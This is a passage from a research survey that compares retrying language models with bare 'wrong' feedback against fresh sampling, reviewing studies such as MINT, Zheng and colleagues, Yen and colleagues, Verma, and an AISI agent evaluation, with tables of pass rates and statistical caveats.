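Stechly and colleagues also found that when the detailed feedback named one faulty pair, GPT-4 gave the two points different colours 94% of the time, and that it changed a correct pair just as often when the feedback wrongly named one. GPT-4 was responding to the feedback, but fixing one pair often left the colouring as a whole wrong. This helps explain why naming the errors helped no more than saying only "not correct".

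The outside checker was essential. When GPT-4 judged its own colourings, only 1 of 100 puzzles ended with a correct answer, although a correct colouring had appeared in 40 of the chats. In a separate test, it accepted only 2 of 100 correct colourings.

### A simulated user who only says "wrong"

*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 586 tasks in reasoning, programming and navigating a simulated household. On each turn, the model can either run Python code or propose a solution. A simulated "lazy user" compares each proposal with the correct solution and, if it fails, replies "Your answer is wrong."

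The model can make only two proposals, so it receives this reply at most once before its final one. A separate limit, k, caps the total number of turns, including those spent running code. The table gives success rates for some of the 20 models.

| Success rate (%) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 26.4 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 12.1 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 45.9 |
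| GPT-3.5 | 2.7 | 16.9 | 24.1 | 31.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama 2 70B (chat version) | 4.3 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 17.9 |

Between the first turn and the fifth, the model gains a Python interpreter, with its error messages and calculation results, and a second chance to propose an answer. These curves therefore don't measure sequential success, although they resemble it. The figures don't separate the effect of the user's reply from the effects of the other changes. GPT-3.5's starting score is also artificially low, because Wang and colleagues dropped the tasks it finished within two turns.

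A model's score can fall as the turn limit k grows. Google's chat-bison model scored 15.9% with two turns and 13.0% with four. Within a single run, the share of tasks solved by turn k cannot fall as k grows, but Wang and colleagues started a new run for each limit and told the model how many steps it had left.

The main results include no independent-sampling baseline. The natural one would have been pass@2, with the same tools available in two separate chats.

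MINT compares the lazy user with a more helpful one. When GPT-4 added written advice during the task, GPT-3.5's success rate at k = 5 rose from 36.2% to 51.4%, and Claude 2's from 39.9% to 50.0%. Part of that gain may be GPT-4's knowledge passing to weaker models, since GPT-4 solved 69.5% of the tasks by itself. GPT-4's own score did not improve with its advice (68.8%). Feedback from a version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context lowered GPT-3.5's score by 10.4 points.

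### Program repair on an equal budget

Researchers had a more practical reason to study retries in programming, since a developer often has tests to run but no correct program to compare with. Olausson and colleagues made the equal-budget comparison standard in this area. On APPS, a collection of programming problems harder than those in HumanEval, their results for GPT-4 were between 0.97 and 1.05 times the baseline, depending on how they divided the budget.

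Other models gave similarly mixed results. On APPS, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from repair, but only with the largest numbers of first drafts. On HumanEval, repair produced relative gains over the baseline of up to 10% for Code Llama and up to 3% for GPT-3.5. Repair was least attractive on small budgets, such as that of a user with five attempts.

The feedback in these experiments contained much more than a verdict, because the model explained what was wrong with the failed program before repairing it. Each repair also started from a first draft rather than from an earlier repair, so two drafts with ten repairs each gave 20 separate second attempts, not two conversations of eleven turns. The results therefore show that even informative feedback may barely justify the extra compute it uses, but they do not measure the effect of "wrong" alone.

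### Counting programs and submissions

*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring this. The study mainly used CodeContests, whose test set has 165 competitive programming problems. Each problem has a few public tests, which the model's programs can be run against during the chat, and hidden tests that decide the final result. A chat ends when a program passes all the public tests or the model runs out of turns, and only the last program is run on the hidden tests.

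Zheng and colleagues used pass n@k, the chance of success when the model writes k programs but submits at most n of them, chosen using the public tests. Ordinary pass@k would be unfair for comparing chats with fresh attempts. If k counted whole chats, a chat of three attempts would count the same as a single fresh program. If k counted programs, the fresh attempts could all be submitted, while each chat submits one.

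Suppose that of N fresh programs for a problem, f pass the public tests and c of those also pass the hidden tests. With C(a, b) again the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the estimate is

1 − Σᵢ [C(f, i) × C(N − f, k − i) / C(N, k)] × [C(f − c, m) / C(f, m)], where m is the smaller of i and n.

The first bracket is the chance that exactly i of the k programs pass the public tests. The second is the chance that all m submissions are still wrong. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

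If f = 4 of N = 10 programs pass the public tests and c = 2 of those are correct, a random sample of three includes at least one that passes the public tests with probability 1 − 20/120 = 5/6. A submission chosen from the sampled programs that pass is correct half the time, so pass 1@3 is 5/12, or 0.417. Submitting all three would give the ordinary pass@3 of 0.533. The difference comes from programs that pass the public tests but are wrong.

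Pass 1@3 compares one chat of up to three attempts with three programs written from scratch, one of which is run on the hidden tests. In the next table, the feedback in the chats includes details of the public test results.

| Model | Temperature | Fresh programs (pass 1@3, %) | One chat (pass 1@3, %) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | −0.7 |
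| Llama 3.0 70B | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.2 | 32.9 | 35.4 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 27.6 | 23.1 | −4.5 |

Zheng and colleagues report that the gains are usually under 2 points, with some losses. A rise within the chat can be misleading. GPT-4o solved 17.0% of the problems with one program and 23.1% within three turns, a rise of 6.1 points, but it would have solved 27.6% with three fresh programs.

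Longer chats did not help either. When limited to 100 programs and 10 submissions, Llama 3.1 70B did best with chats of at most three turns. Ordinary pass@10 kept rising with every added turn, but it ignores the extra programs generated in a longer chat.

### Reducing the feedback to pass or fail

The same study varied how much information about the public tests the feedback included. In one version, the model received only a pass/fail verdict and a request to try again. This is the closest any study before 2025 came to directly testing binary retries. Zheng and colleagues estimated pass 1@3 at temperature 0.2, and pass 100@300, which allows 100 chats of up to three turns each, at temperature 1.0.

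| Feedback | 70B, 1@3 | 70B, 100@300 | 8B, 1@3 | 8B, 100@300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fresh programs) | 27.3 | 53.5 | 11.9 | 28.0 |
| Pass/fail only | 28.8 | 55.9 | 10.9 | 30.9 |
| Failed tests in detail | 29.5 | 56.2 | 10.9 | 29.5 |
| Failed and passed tests in detail | 29.5 | 55.0 | 10.7 | 30.4 |
| Step-by-step debugger output | 26.5 | 54.8 | 9.9 | 29.1 |

Both columns for each model size refer to Llama 3.1. With binary feedback, the larger model gained 1.5 points over sampling fresh programs on the small budget and 2.4 on the large one. The smaller model lost 1.0 point on the small budget and gained 2.9 on the large one. On 165 problems, these differences are only two to five problems, so they are weak evidence of a real effect in either direction, though they rule out a large effect for these models.

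The feedback here was also less reliable than an answer key. If a wrong program passed the public tests, the chat ended and the model got no chance to fix it. The same tests were used to check fresh samples, so the comparison is still fair, but the gain from retrying might differ with a more reliable checker.

More detailed feedback barely improved results over the verdict alone, and debugger output gave worse results than the verdict in all four columns. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models usually failed contest problems because they did not know a suitable algorithm, and seeing which test failed does not give them one.

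They also measured how much each program resembled the one before it, standardising variable names and formatting so that superficial edits didn't count as changes. The more detailed the feedback, the more alike successive programs were. Detailed feedback seems to encourage patching, which suits a small bug but wastes attempts when the whole approach is wrong. A bare verdict gives the model less to patch, and it produced more varied programs. Binary retries were therefore more like fresh attempts, which fits the similar scores of the two.

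Changing the request at the end of the message made little difference. Llama 3.1 70B scored 24.1% on pass 1@3 at temperature 1.0 when the message ended with a plain request to try again, and 25.2% when it ended with a request to fix the failing test. On the large budget, the model scored slightly higher with the plain request (56.2% against 55.7%). The 8B model scored higher with the plain request on both budgets.

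Retries improved more when they included instructions on how to think. In a method called CoT-retry, the model first attempts the problem normally. After the first failure, it also receives guidelines for planning a solution, and after the second, it is asked to write a naive solution and improve it. GPT-4o reached 31.5% on pass 1@3 with this method, compared with 23.1% for ordinary retries. But similar prompts also raised its score from 27.6% to 29.0% when it wrote fresh programs instead of retrying, so the verdict does not explain the whole gain.

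Zheng and colleagues used this method to collect 200 chats for each of about 13,000 training problems. Llama 3.1 70B solved 1,105 of these problems only on a second or third attempt, after all 200 first attempts had failed, and 485 others only on a first attempt. The 1,105 late solutions suggest that retries can solve problems that fresh attempts rarely solve. However, several hundred more fresh attempts might also have solved some of these problems, and the model received test details and planning advice with its retries. After the model was trained on the successful chats, retries raised its pass 1@3 score at temperature 1.0 by 3.5 points, whereas they had not raised it before training.

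### Refinement scores in 2025

By 2025, benchmark designers were building retries into their scores. ICPC-Eval, a set of competitive programming problems, introduced Refine@K, the share of problems a model solves within K turns. According to *CP-Agent* (2026), the model first sees the full problem, and on each later turn it also sees its previous response and the feedback from running it. Refine@K therefore measures success over sequential attempts, but with execution feedback rather than only the word "wrong".

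*CP-Agent* argues that Refine@K measures a model's ability to use feedback better than pass@K does, because pass@K can reward a lucky extra sample. But Refine@K also rewards luck, so it needs to be compared with pass@K. Refine@K can be higher or lower than pass@K. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model trained to repair program specifications scored 82.7% on refine@16 and 61.3% on pass@16, while in *InteractBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with refinement (67.7% against 70.5% at five attempts).

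*OJBench* (2025), another contest benchmark, used feedback closer to binary. The model saw its failed program and the kind of error, such as "wrong answer", "time limit exceeded" or "compile error". These labels give more information than a single "wrong" for every failure, because a compile error is often an oversight in otherwise sound code, while a program that is too slow may need a different algorithm. *OJBench* uses this distinction to explain why some errors are easier to repair than others.

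Outside programming, *RefineBench* (2025) tested refinement on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, scoring each response against a checklist of requirements. Most models improved little when they revised their answers over five turns without feedback, but most improved greatly when they received feedback to guide the revision.

Binary feedback falls between these two settings, and *RefineBench* gives some reason to expect results closer to the one without the checklist. In that setting, models struggled to identify which requirement they had missed, and reasoning models kept revising the parts they had already dealt with. If told only "wrong", they would know that something was missing, but not what. Neither setting tested this prediction.

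### What each design can answer

| Study | Feedback | Baseline | Result | Can it show whether binary retries beat pass@k? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Request to find problems, with an answer key deciding when to stop | Random guesses among the remaining options | GPT-3.5: 89.7% against 87.9%; GPT-4: 85.5% against 91.0% | No, it lacks fresh attempts |
| Stechly and colleagues | "Not correct", or a list of errors | 15 fresh answers | About 40% for both | Roughly, but temperatures differ and the sample is small |
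| Wang and colleagues | "Your answer is wrong", at most once before the last proposal | None in the main results | GPT-3.5: 2.7% to 36.2% over five turns | No, tool use accounts for an unknown part of the rise |
| Olausson and colleagues | Written explanation of the failure | Equal number of fresh programs | GPT-4 on APPS: 0.97 to 1.05 times the baseline | No, the feedback is too rich |
| Zheng and colleagues | Pass/fail on public tests | Equal numbers of fresh programs and submissions | −1.0 to +2.9 points | Yes, for chats of up to three turns with an imperfect checker |
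| ICPC-Eval | Results of running the program | None within Refine@K itself | Share of problems solved within K turns | No, it would need binary feedback and a pass@K run |
| *RefineBench* | None, or guidance on what to revise | Earlier turns | Little gain without feedback, large gain with it | No, it has neither binary feedback nor fresh attempts |

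## Direct comparisons of binary retries and pass@5 in 2026

Two experiments from 2026 compare binary retries directly with fresh attempts, and their results differ. Yen and colleagues gave four large models five attempts at programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when told that its code had failed, Gemini 3 Flash did somewhat better, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash barely changed. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested five coding models small enough to run on a home computer. Four solved fewer tasks when told that their code had failed than with fresh attempts, and the fifth did about equally well either way.

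### The programming tasks and the retry message

Yen and colleagues took their programming tasks from *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which built them from two older sets of short Python problems. Each task pairs an easier problem with a harder one that can reuse its solution. In one task, the easier function checks whether a bank account's balance ever drops below zero, and the harder one does the same for several accounts. Yu and colleagues had a language model write the harder problems, along with draft solutions and test inputs. They then corrected the solutions by hand and ran them to get the expected outputs.

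Yen and colleagues used 45 tasks from MBPP Pro and 40 from HumanEval Pro. They set the temperature to 0.7 and ran every condition three times. Every fresh attempt used the same prompt, which contained both problem statements but no tests. In the retry conditions, the prompt also included the attempt number and, from the second attempt on, every earlier program with its feedback. The binary feedback was "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests. Please revise the code." They also instructed the model to review its earlier attempts and "provide an improved answer".

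Another condition used test-detail feedback instead, which covered at most two failed tests and included the call that each one made.

Yen and colleagues sent the whole history as a single user message, whereas in an ordinary chat the earlier programs would appear as the model's own replies. Models may react differently to the two formats, so the results might not carry over exactly to someone typing "wrong, try again" into a chat window.

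| Tasks | Model | Pass@5 (%) | Binary retries (%) | Retry gain, binary (points) | Test-detail retries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro | Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | +17 | 98.5 |
| MBPP Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | +10 | 97.8 |
| MBPP Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | −1 | 77.0 |
| MBPP Pro | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | +3 | 67.4 |
| HumanEval Pro | Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | +26 | 97.5 |
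| HumanEval Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | +8 | 89.2 |
| HumanEval Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | +3 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval Pro | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 0 | 45.8 |

With so few tasks, the smaller differences could be due to chance. If retries and fresh attempts gave different results on a third of 40 tasks, the retry gain would have a standard error of 8 or 9 points. The three runs reduce the noise on each task but don't add tasks. Sonnet's gain on HumanEval Pro is about three times that standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's is about one standard error, but Gemini gained on both sets of tasks, which makes a real effect more likely.

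For DeepSeek and Qwen, the largest change in either direction was 3.3 points. Both did much better when the feedback included test details, which shows they could use feedback that contained more than a verdict.

Test details also helped Sonnet and Gemini much more than binary feedback did. On MBPP Pro, Sonnet's gain from binary feedback was 49% of its gain from test details, and Gemini's was 21%. On HumanEval Pro, the figures were 42% for Sonnet and 13% for Gemini.

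### Why Sonnet might have gained

Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out for itself why its code failed. This is plausible for programs, because a program's text fully determines what it does. A model told that its program is wrong can trace it on a few inputs to look for the bug.

However, besides the verdict, the retry prompt included the earlier programs, the attempt number and a request for an improvement, all of which were missing from the fresh prompt. Sonnet might have done just as well if the prompt had included its last program and a request for a better one, with no mention of a failure. Li and Li used controls of this kind in their work on Lean proofs, but Yen and colleagues did not, so their experiment measures the effect of the whole retry prompt.

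In separate runs, Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier programs in the prompt with a summary of those attempts. Across 800 matched pairs of runs on each set of programming tasks, this raised the success rate by only 1.8 points on MBPP Pro and 0.5 on HumanEval Pro. The exact text of the earlier programs therefore seems to matter little in coding. But the summary still contained information about the earlier attempts, and these runs used temperature 0, so they don't show what would happen if the model saw only the verdict.

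Telling the model in advance that feedback would follow a failure may also have raised its score on the first attempt. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, seven models averaged 53% on the first attempt with the retry prompt and 48% with the plain one. The test used only 30 tasks, so the difference may be due to chance. A five-point increase on the first attempt would account for about half of Gemini's gain in coding, but only a small part of Sonnet's.

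Temperature may also have affected the results. Yen and colleagues did not tune it, and if Sonnet writes nearly the same program every time at 0.7, the shared temperature put its fresh attempts at a disadvantage.

### Tests that check things the prompt leaves out

Yen and colleagues started with 50 tasks from each benchmark and found that ten from HumanEval Pro and five from MBPP Pro were defective. The tests for these tasks call a function that the prompt never names, so a correct program fails unless the model guesses the name or learns it from the feedback. The coding scores above exclude these tasks.

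The bank account task is one of the 15. Its prompt mistakenly names the multi-account function `below_zero`, the same name as the single-account function, but the tests call `any_account_below_zero`. Sonnet first called its function `below_zero_main`. After seeing a failed test, it changed the name, kept the logic and passed. If the feedback had said only that the code had failed, Sonnet could have searched for a nonexistent bug.

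The screening compared only function names, and Yen and colleagues acknowledge that other defects may remain. For example, a test might require a list when the prompt also allows a tuple, or pass the arguments in an order the prompt does not specify.

The scores give some reason to suspect this. Sonnet solved 35.8% of the HumanEval Pro tasks with five fresh attempts but 97.5% with test details, a gain equivalent to solving 96% of the tasks the fresh attempts left unsolved. In Arimbur's experiments with error messages, models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the code refers to something undefined, but only about 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong result. A success rate near 96% looks more like correcting an interface than solving a hard problem, although Sonnet 4.6 is also newer than the models Arimbur tested.

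The pass@5 scores are also surprisingly low compared with older results. Yu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 72.6% of HumanEval Pro in one attempt. The much newer Sonnet 4.6 solved only about half that share of Yen and colleagues' 40 tasks, even with five attempts at each. Either these tasks are much harder than the benchmark's average, or the models lacked something they needed to pass the tests. The second explanation would fit Yu and colleagues' error analysis, which found that name errors were a major cause of failure across models even though the prompts included information about the functions.

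Test results do not always produce large gains either. On *InteractBench*, a set of competitive programming problems, a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 solved 51.3% with five fresh attempts and 49.1% with five attempts that included feedback from running the code. In Yen and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary version gained 18 and 23 points from test details. Failed attempts at their tasks may therefore be unusually easy to fix once the model has the tests' expected results.

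Binary feedback could also help when the prompt omits details. Suppose a prompt doesn't specify whether a function should return a list or a tuple, the tests require a tuple, and the model chooses a list 90% of the time. Five fresh attempts include at least one tuple with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. If the model is told "failed" and switches to the other option, it succeeds within two attempts. This is answer exclusion applied to a short list of interpretations, and the model doesn't need to find any mistake in the program's logic.

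Such a gain would be real, and useful to someone whose own requests are ambiguous, but it would be weak evidence about whether Sonnet can find bugs without help. Comparing each program that passed after binary feedback with the failed one before it would test this directly. If most of the changes concern names, formats and unusual inputs, the models were probably guessing what the tests required, whereas mostly fixing errors in the algorithm would make the self-diagnosis explanation much stronger.

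### Binary feedback on knowledge tasks

Yen and colleagues also tested binary feedback on the domain-knowledge part of the CL-bench benchmark. According to *CL-bench* (2026), the benchmark's tasks depend on new or obscure information that the prompt supplies in long documents such as manuals, research papers and reports. The domain-knowledge part has 663 tasks, and its grading rubrics average 16.7 requirements per task. Yen and colleagues used 30 tasks per model, and another language model checked each answer against the rubric.

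An answer passes only if it meets every requirement. If a model met each of 17 requirements with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would pass 17% of the time. Five models had lower pass@5 scores than that, between 3% and 13%. Binary retries raised the score by an average of only 1 point across six models. With 30 tasks, one extra success raises a model's score by 3.3 points, so the pass rate is too coarse to show whether the verdict led to partial improvements.

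For this reason, Yen and colleagues also measured criterion repair, the share of requirements missed in the first attempt that the best attempt meets. The best attempt is the one that meets the most requirements, or the latest such attempt if several tie. For example, if the first attempt misses four requirements and the best attempt meets three of them, criterion repair is 75%.

Fresh attempts can also score well on this measure. Some omissions are accidents that another attempt avoids, and picking the best of five answers favours those with fewer of them. The rate for binary feedback should therefore be compared with the rate for fresh attempts, not with zero.

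| Model | Fresh attempts (%) | Binary retries (%) | Critic without the rubric (%) | Critic with the rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1 | 33.9 | 44.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8 | 28.5 | 42.0 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 37.9 | 34.8 | 30.7 | 72.2 |
| All five | 36.5 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 73.8 |

Across the five models, the repair rate was 2.1 percentage points lower with binary retries than with fresh attempts (95% interval for the difference: −11.5 to +5.8). The interval rules out a large benefit from binary retries, but a gain of a few points remains possible. No model repaired noticeably more with the verdict than without it.

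The critics in the last two columns were language models that wrote comments on each failed answer. Comments from a critic that had not seen the rubric helped no more on average than fresh attempts, so a longer message alone was not enough. When the critic had seen the rubric, the repair rate doubled. In every condition, the best attempt missed only 2% to 3% of the requirements that the first attempt had met.

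The result fits the prediction drawn earlier from *RefineBench* that a bare verdict would help little more than no feedback.

Yen and colleagues describe a task in which the model acts as a strength coach for women, and a user who plays on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The rubric requires the model to decline and to give the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro declined on every attempt but kept citing the netball team instead, even with a critic that had access to the rubric. Feedback of only "failed" would not have shown whether the mistake was declining or the reason given.

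However, the missing information is usually available to the model. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 items specifying what CL-bench tasks require and traced 95.5% of them to the task or its documents. A model told "failed" could in principle find what it had missed by rereading the documents. But it seems that the verdict did not lead models to do this, or that they did not recognise what they had missed.

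Yen and colleagues conclude that the value of binary feedback depends on the model and the benchmark. The data support this only partly, because Sonnet 4.6 is not among the five models in the table. Gemini 3 Flash is the only model with results for both criterion repair and binary feedback in coding. Its solve rate on programming tasks was 8 to 10 points higher with binary retries than with fresh attempts, but its repair rate for requirements on the knowledge tasks was 2.3 points lower. This suggests the type of task matters, but both differences could be due to chance. Nobody has shown that Sonnet would fail to benefit on knowledge tasks.

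### Gains from sampling and gains from feedback

Yen and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how much models gained from extra fresh attempts and how much they gained from feedback. For 26 combinations of model and benchmark, they measured how much attempts two to five added under each method. The rank correlation between these gains was −0.08, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship.

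The calculation doesn't include binary feedback, so it isn't evidence that binary retries differ from resampling. For each combination, Yen and colleagues used whichever richer form of feedback gave the highest score. They also left out the programming tasks, the only ones where binary feedback made a clear difference.

The gains from retries and from pass@5 would probably be more closely related if the feedback were only a verdict, because any model that ignores the verdict gains equally from both. Richer feedback weakens the relationship because it can give the model information that no number of fresh attempts would.

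The correlation is uncertain even for richer feedback. Its 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31, and the calculation assumes that the 26 combinations are independent, although the same models and benchmarks appear repeatedly. Eleven combinations gained nothing from fresh attempts, so they can't be ranked against each other by that gain. On AdvancedIF, four of the seven models reached 100% with feedback, so their gain from feedback equaled the share of tasks they had failed on the first attempt.

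### What the retries cost

Yen and colleagues compared dollar costs at the prices companies charge for model access, counting attempts only up to the first success under both methods. On MBPP Pro, up to three attempts with feedback cost on average 0.94 times as much as up to five fresh attempts, and up to four cost 1.06 times as much. On HumanEval Pro, the figures were 0.79 and 0.92. Retries can therefore cost about the same as fresh attempts even though their prompts are longer.

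These figures come from runs with test details, where Sonnet and Gemini solved almost every task and could often stop early. Binary retries fail more often, so they use more attempts, and each new attempt includes a longer history. They would therefore cost more relative to fresh attempts, possibly enough that a user with a fixed budget could run extra fresh attempts instead. Sonnet's gain from retries is large enough that it might remain if both methods had the same budget, but Gemini's might not.

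The study's most striking cost comparison also depends on richer feedback. On 28 of the knowledge tasks, the best models solved about 14% with five fresh attempts, while Opus 4.7 solved 50% when it received written advice between its five attempts. The costs for these tasks cover only the model's answers, not the advice.

Yen and colleagues used the same runs to test how best to choose a model for a system that gives test details after each failure. They picked the best of the four coding models on ten sample tasks, then measured its score on other tasks with five attempts and test details. Choosing by results from three attempts with feedback gave a score 8 points higher on MBPP Pro, and 26 points higher on HumanEval Pro, than choosing by pass@5. The choice would be much easier using the binary scores in the coding table, since Sonnet comes first on both sets of tasks by either measure.

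### Models that submit the same program again

The models that gained least from binary feedback also tended to resubmit the same program. Yen and colleagues found that 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised programs were identical to the previous one, as were 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted an unchanged program.

Yen and colleagues do not state which kind of feedback these runs used. The counts probably come from runs with test details, since their closer analysis of coding revisions and their example of an identical resubmission both use such runs. If so, Qwen often repeated its program even after seeing a test it had failed. It is unknown how often Qwen does this after being told only "failed".

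In the bank account task, for example, Qwen's second and third attempts were copies of its first, although the feedback showed the name of the function the tests were calling. The fourth attempt included a note that the problem statement contained a copying error, but it kept the old function name. The fifth attempt was again identical to the first.

Qwen's binary retries did about as well as its fresh attempts, even though a high repeat rate might be expected to produce a negative retry gain. Qwen may have repeated programs less often after a bare verdict. Its fresh attempts at temperature 0.7 may also have included many identical programs, so repeating a program would put the retries at little disadvantage. Telling these explanations apart requires counting repeats among the fresh attempts as well.

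### A loss for small models

Verma compared binary retries with fresh sampling on MBPP+, a set of 378 short programming tasks. Each model first wrote one program at temperature 0. If it failed, the model got up to eight more attempts at temperature 0.8. In one condition, each attempt started fresh from the original prompt. In another, the prompt also included the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect, with no further information.

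Both conditions in Yen and colleagues' study started from the same first attempts, so differences in those attempts can't explain any gap between the results. Using 378 tasks also makes differences of a few points easier to detect.

| Model | Solved on first attempt (%) | Failure notice minus fresh attempts, after eight retries (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1 | −13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6 | −6.1 |
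| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9 | −1.9 |

The losses are statistically significant for every model except the last. Compared only with first attempts, they would have looked like gains. The 1.5B model rose from 56.6% on its first attempt to 68.8% after retries with the failure notice, but it reached 74.9% with fresh attempts.

The failure notice made the models much more likely to repeat themselves. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, depending on the model and the feedback. Among fresh attempts, 2% to 14% were nearly identical to the previous attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash's rate of 48% in Yen and colleagues' study is within the range for retries, so ordinary sampling is unlikely to explain it, although the models and temperatures differ.

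Verma argues that a retry tends to preserve the failed program's approach, which does less harm when first attempts are better. The table fits this explanation, since the loss shrinks as the first-attempt score rises. But the first-attempt score can't predict the gain from retries across benchmarks. Sonnet solved only 35.8% of Yen and colleagues' HumanEval Pro tasks in five fresh attempts, so its first-attempt score must have been fairly low. It still gained 26 points from binary retries.

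The different results are more likely due to what the models do with a failed program. Small models from 2024 mostly copied it with minor edits, while Sonnet 4.6 always changed something and often found a version that passed. The two experiments also differ in their tasks, retry prompts and number of attempts, so they can't show how capable a model must be before binary retries help.

Verma's results also affect how to read studies that use retries as the baseline. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on maths, programming, language and visual puzzles. In one condition, a model could revise its answer for up to ten attempts, seeing its earlier work but receiving no comments. Success rose by 8 to 21 points from the first attempt to the tenth, depending on the type of task. When the best available teacher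 model commented on each failure, the gains increased to between 18 and 37 points.

Cupiał and colleagues treat the condition without comments as a measure of what repeated attempts achieve by themselves. But their experiment has no pass@10 condition, and seeing an earlier wrong answer can lower a model's chance of success. If it did here, fresh attempts would have given a higher baseline, and part of the apparent benefit of the teacher's comments would come from undoing the harm of showing the old answer.

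## Frontier agents with and without a correctness verdict

Yen and colleagues measured the effect of their whole retry prompt, not the verdict alone. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) isolated the verdict's effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by giving six large models the same request to try again, with and without the verdict. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

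The models were Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each worked as an agent, meaning that a program called the model repeatedly until it finished or ran out of budget. On three of the five benchmarks, the model could also run commands and Python code between calls.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tools | Checker | Token budget per run |
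|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 100 expert questions from many fields | No | Grading model with an answer key | 5 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 changes to real software | Yes | Tests | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 advanced maths problems | Yes | Verification code | 10 million |
| TerminalBench | 86 tasks on a computer's command line | Yes | Tests | 10 million |
| HealthBench | 100 difficult health conversations | No | Grading model with doctors' rubrics | 10 million |

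### The same request, with or without a verdict

In the condition without a verdict, the model received the message "Your answer has been saved" after every submission, right or wrong. In the other condition, it learned whether each submission was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In both conditions, if the run continued after a submission, the model was also asked to consider whether its previous approach was likely to be right, then refine the answer or try a substantially different approach.

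Each model made five runs per task in each condition, with up to 999 submissions per run. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced its older turns with a summary written by the model. In a long run, the model might therefore see only a summary of its early rejected answers.

To avoid paying for endless loops, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. Submissions normally counted as consecutive only if the agent ran no commands or code between them, but on FrontierMath they counted even if it did.

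A run counted as solved if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it. Without this rule, the condition with a verdict would have an advantage, because a "correct" verdict ends the run before the model can abandon the right answer. But the rule also makes the condition without a verdict look better than it would to a user, who would not know which submission to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission in that condition, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer kept it.

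### What the verdict added

Each gain in the next table is the share of tasks solved by the end of the run minus the share solved on the first submission, averaged over the six models. The last column shows the factor by which the verdict multiplied the odds of eventually solving the task, estimated with a regression that compares runs on the same task. A factor of 1 means no effect.

| Benchmark | Gain without verdict (points) | Gain with verdict (points) | Difference | Effect on the odds (95% interval) |
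|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 15.9 | 2.2 (1.8 to 2.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.4) |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.3) |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 (0.9 to 1.2) |

The verdict's effect is statistically significant on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, but not on FrontierMath or TerminalBench. The regression lets the effect vary with a model's release date, so these factors are not simple averages over the six models. On SWE-Bench Pro, the verdict helped newer models significantly less than older ones. The other benchmarks showed no clear trend with release date.

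The 4.0-point difference in gains on TerminalBench is not significant, although the smaller 3.3-point difference on SWE-Bench Pro is. Going by the published totals, about 66% of TerminalBench runs were eventually solved in each condition. The gains differ because about 53% of runs with a verdict were right on the first submission, compared with 57% of runs without one. The models had received no feedback by then, so the verdict itself cannot explain this gap. It could be due to chance, or the models may submit a first answer more hastily if they know that a verdict will follow.

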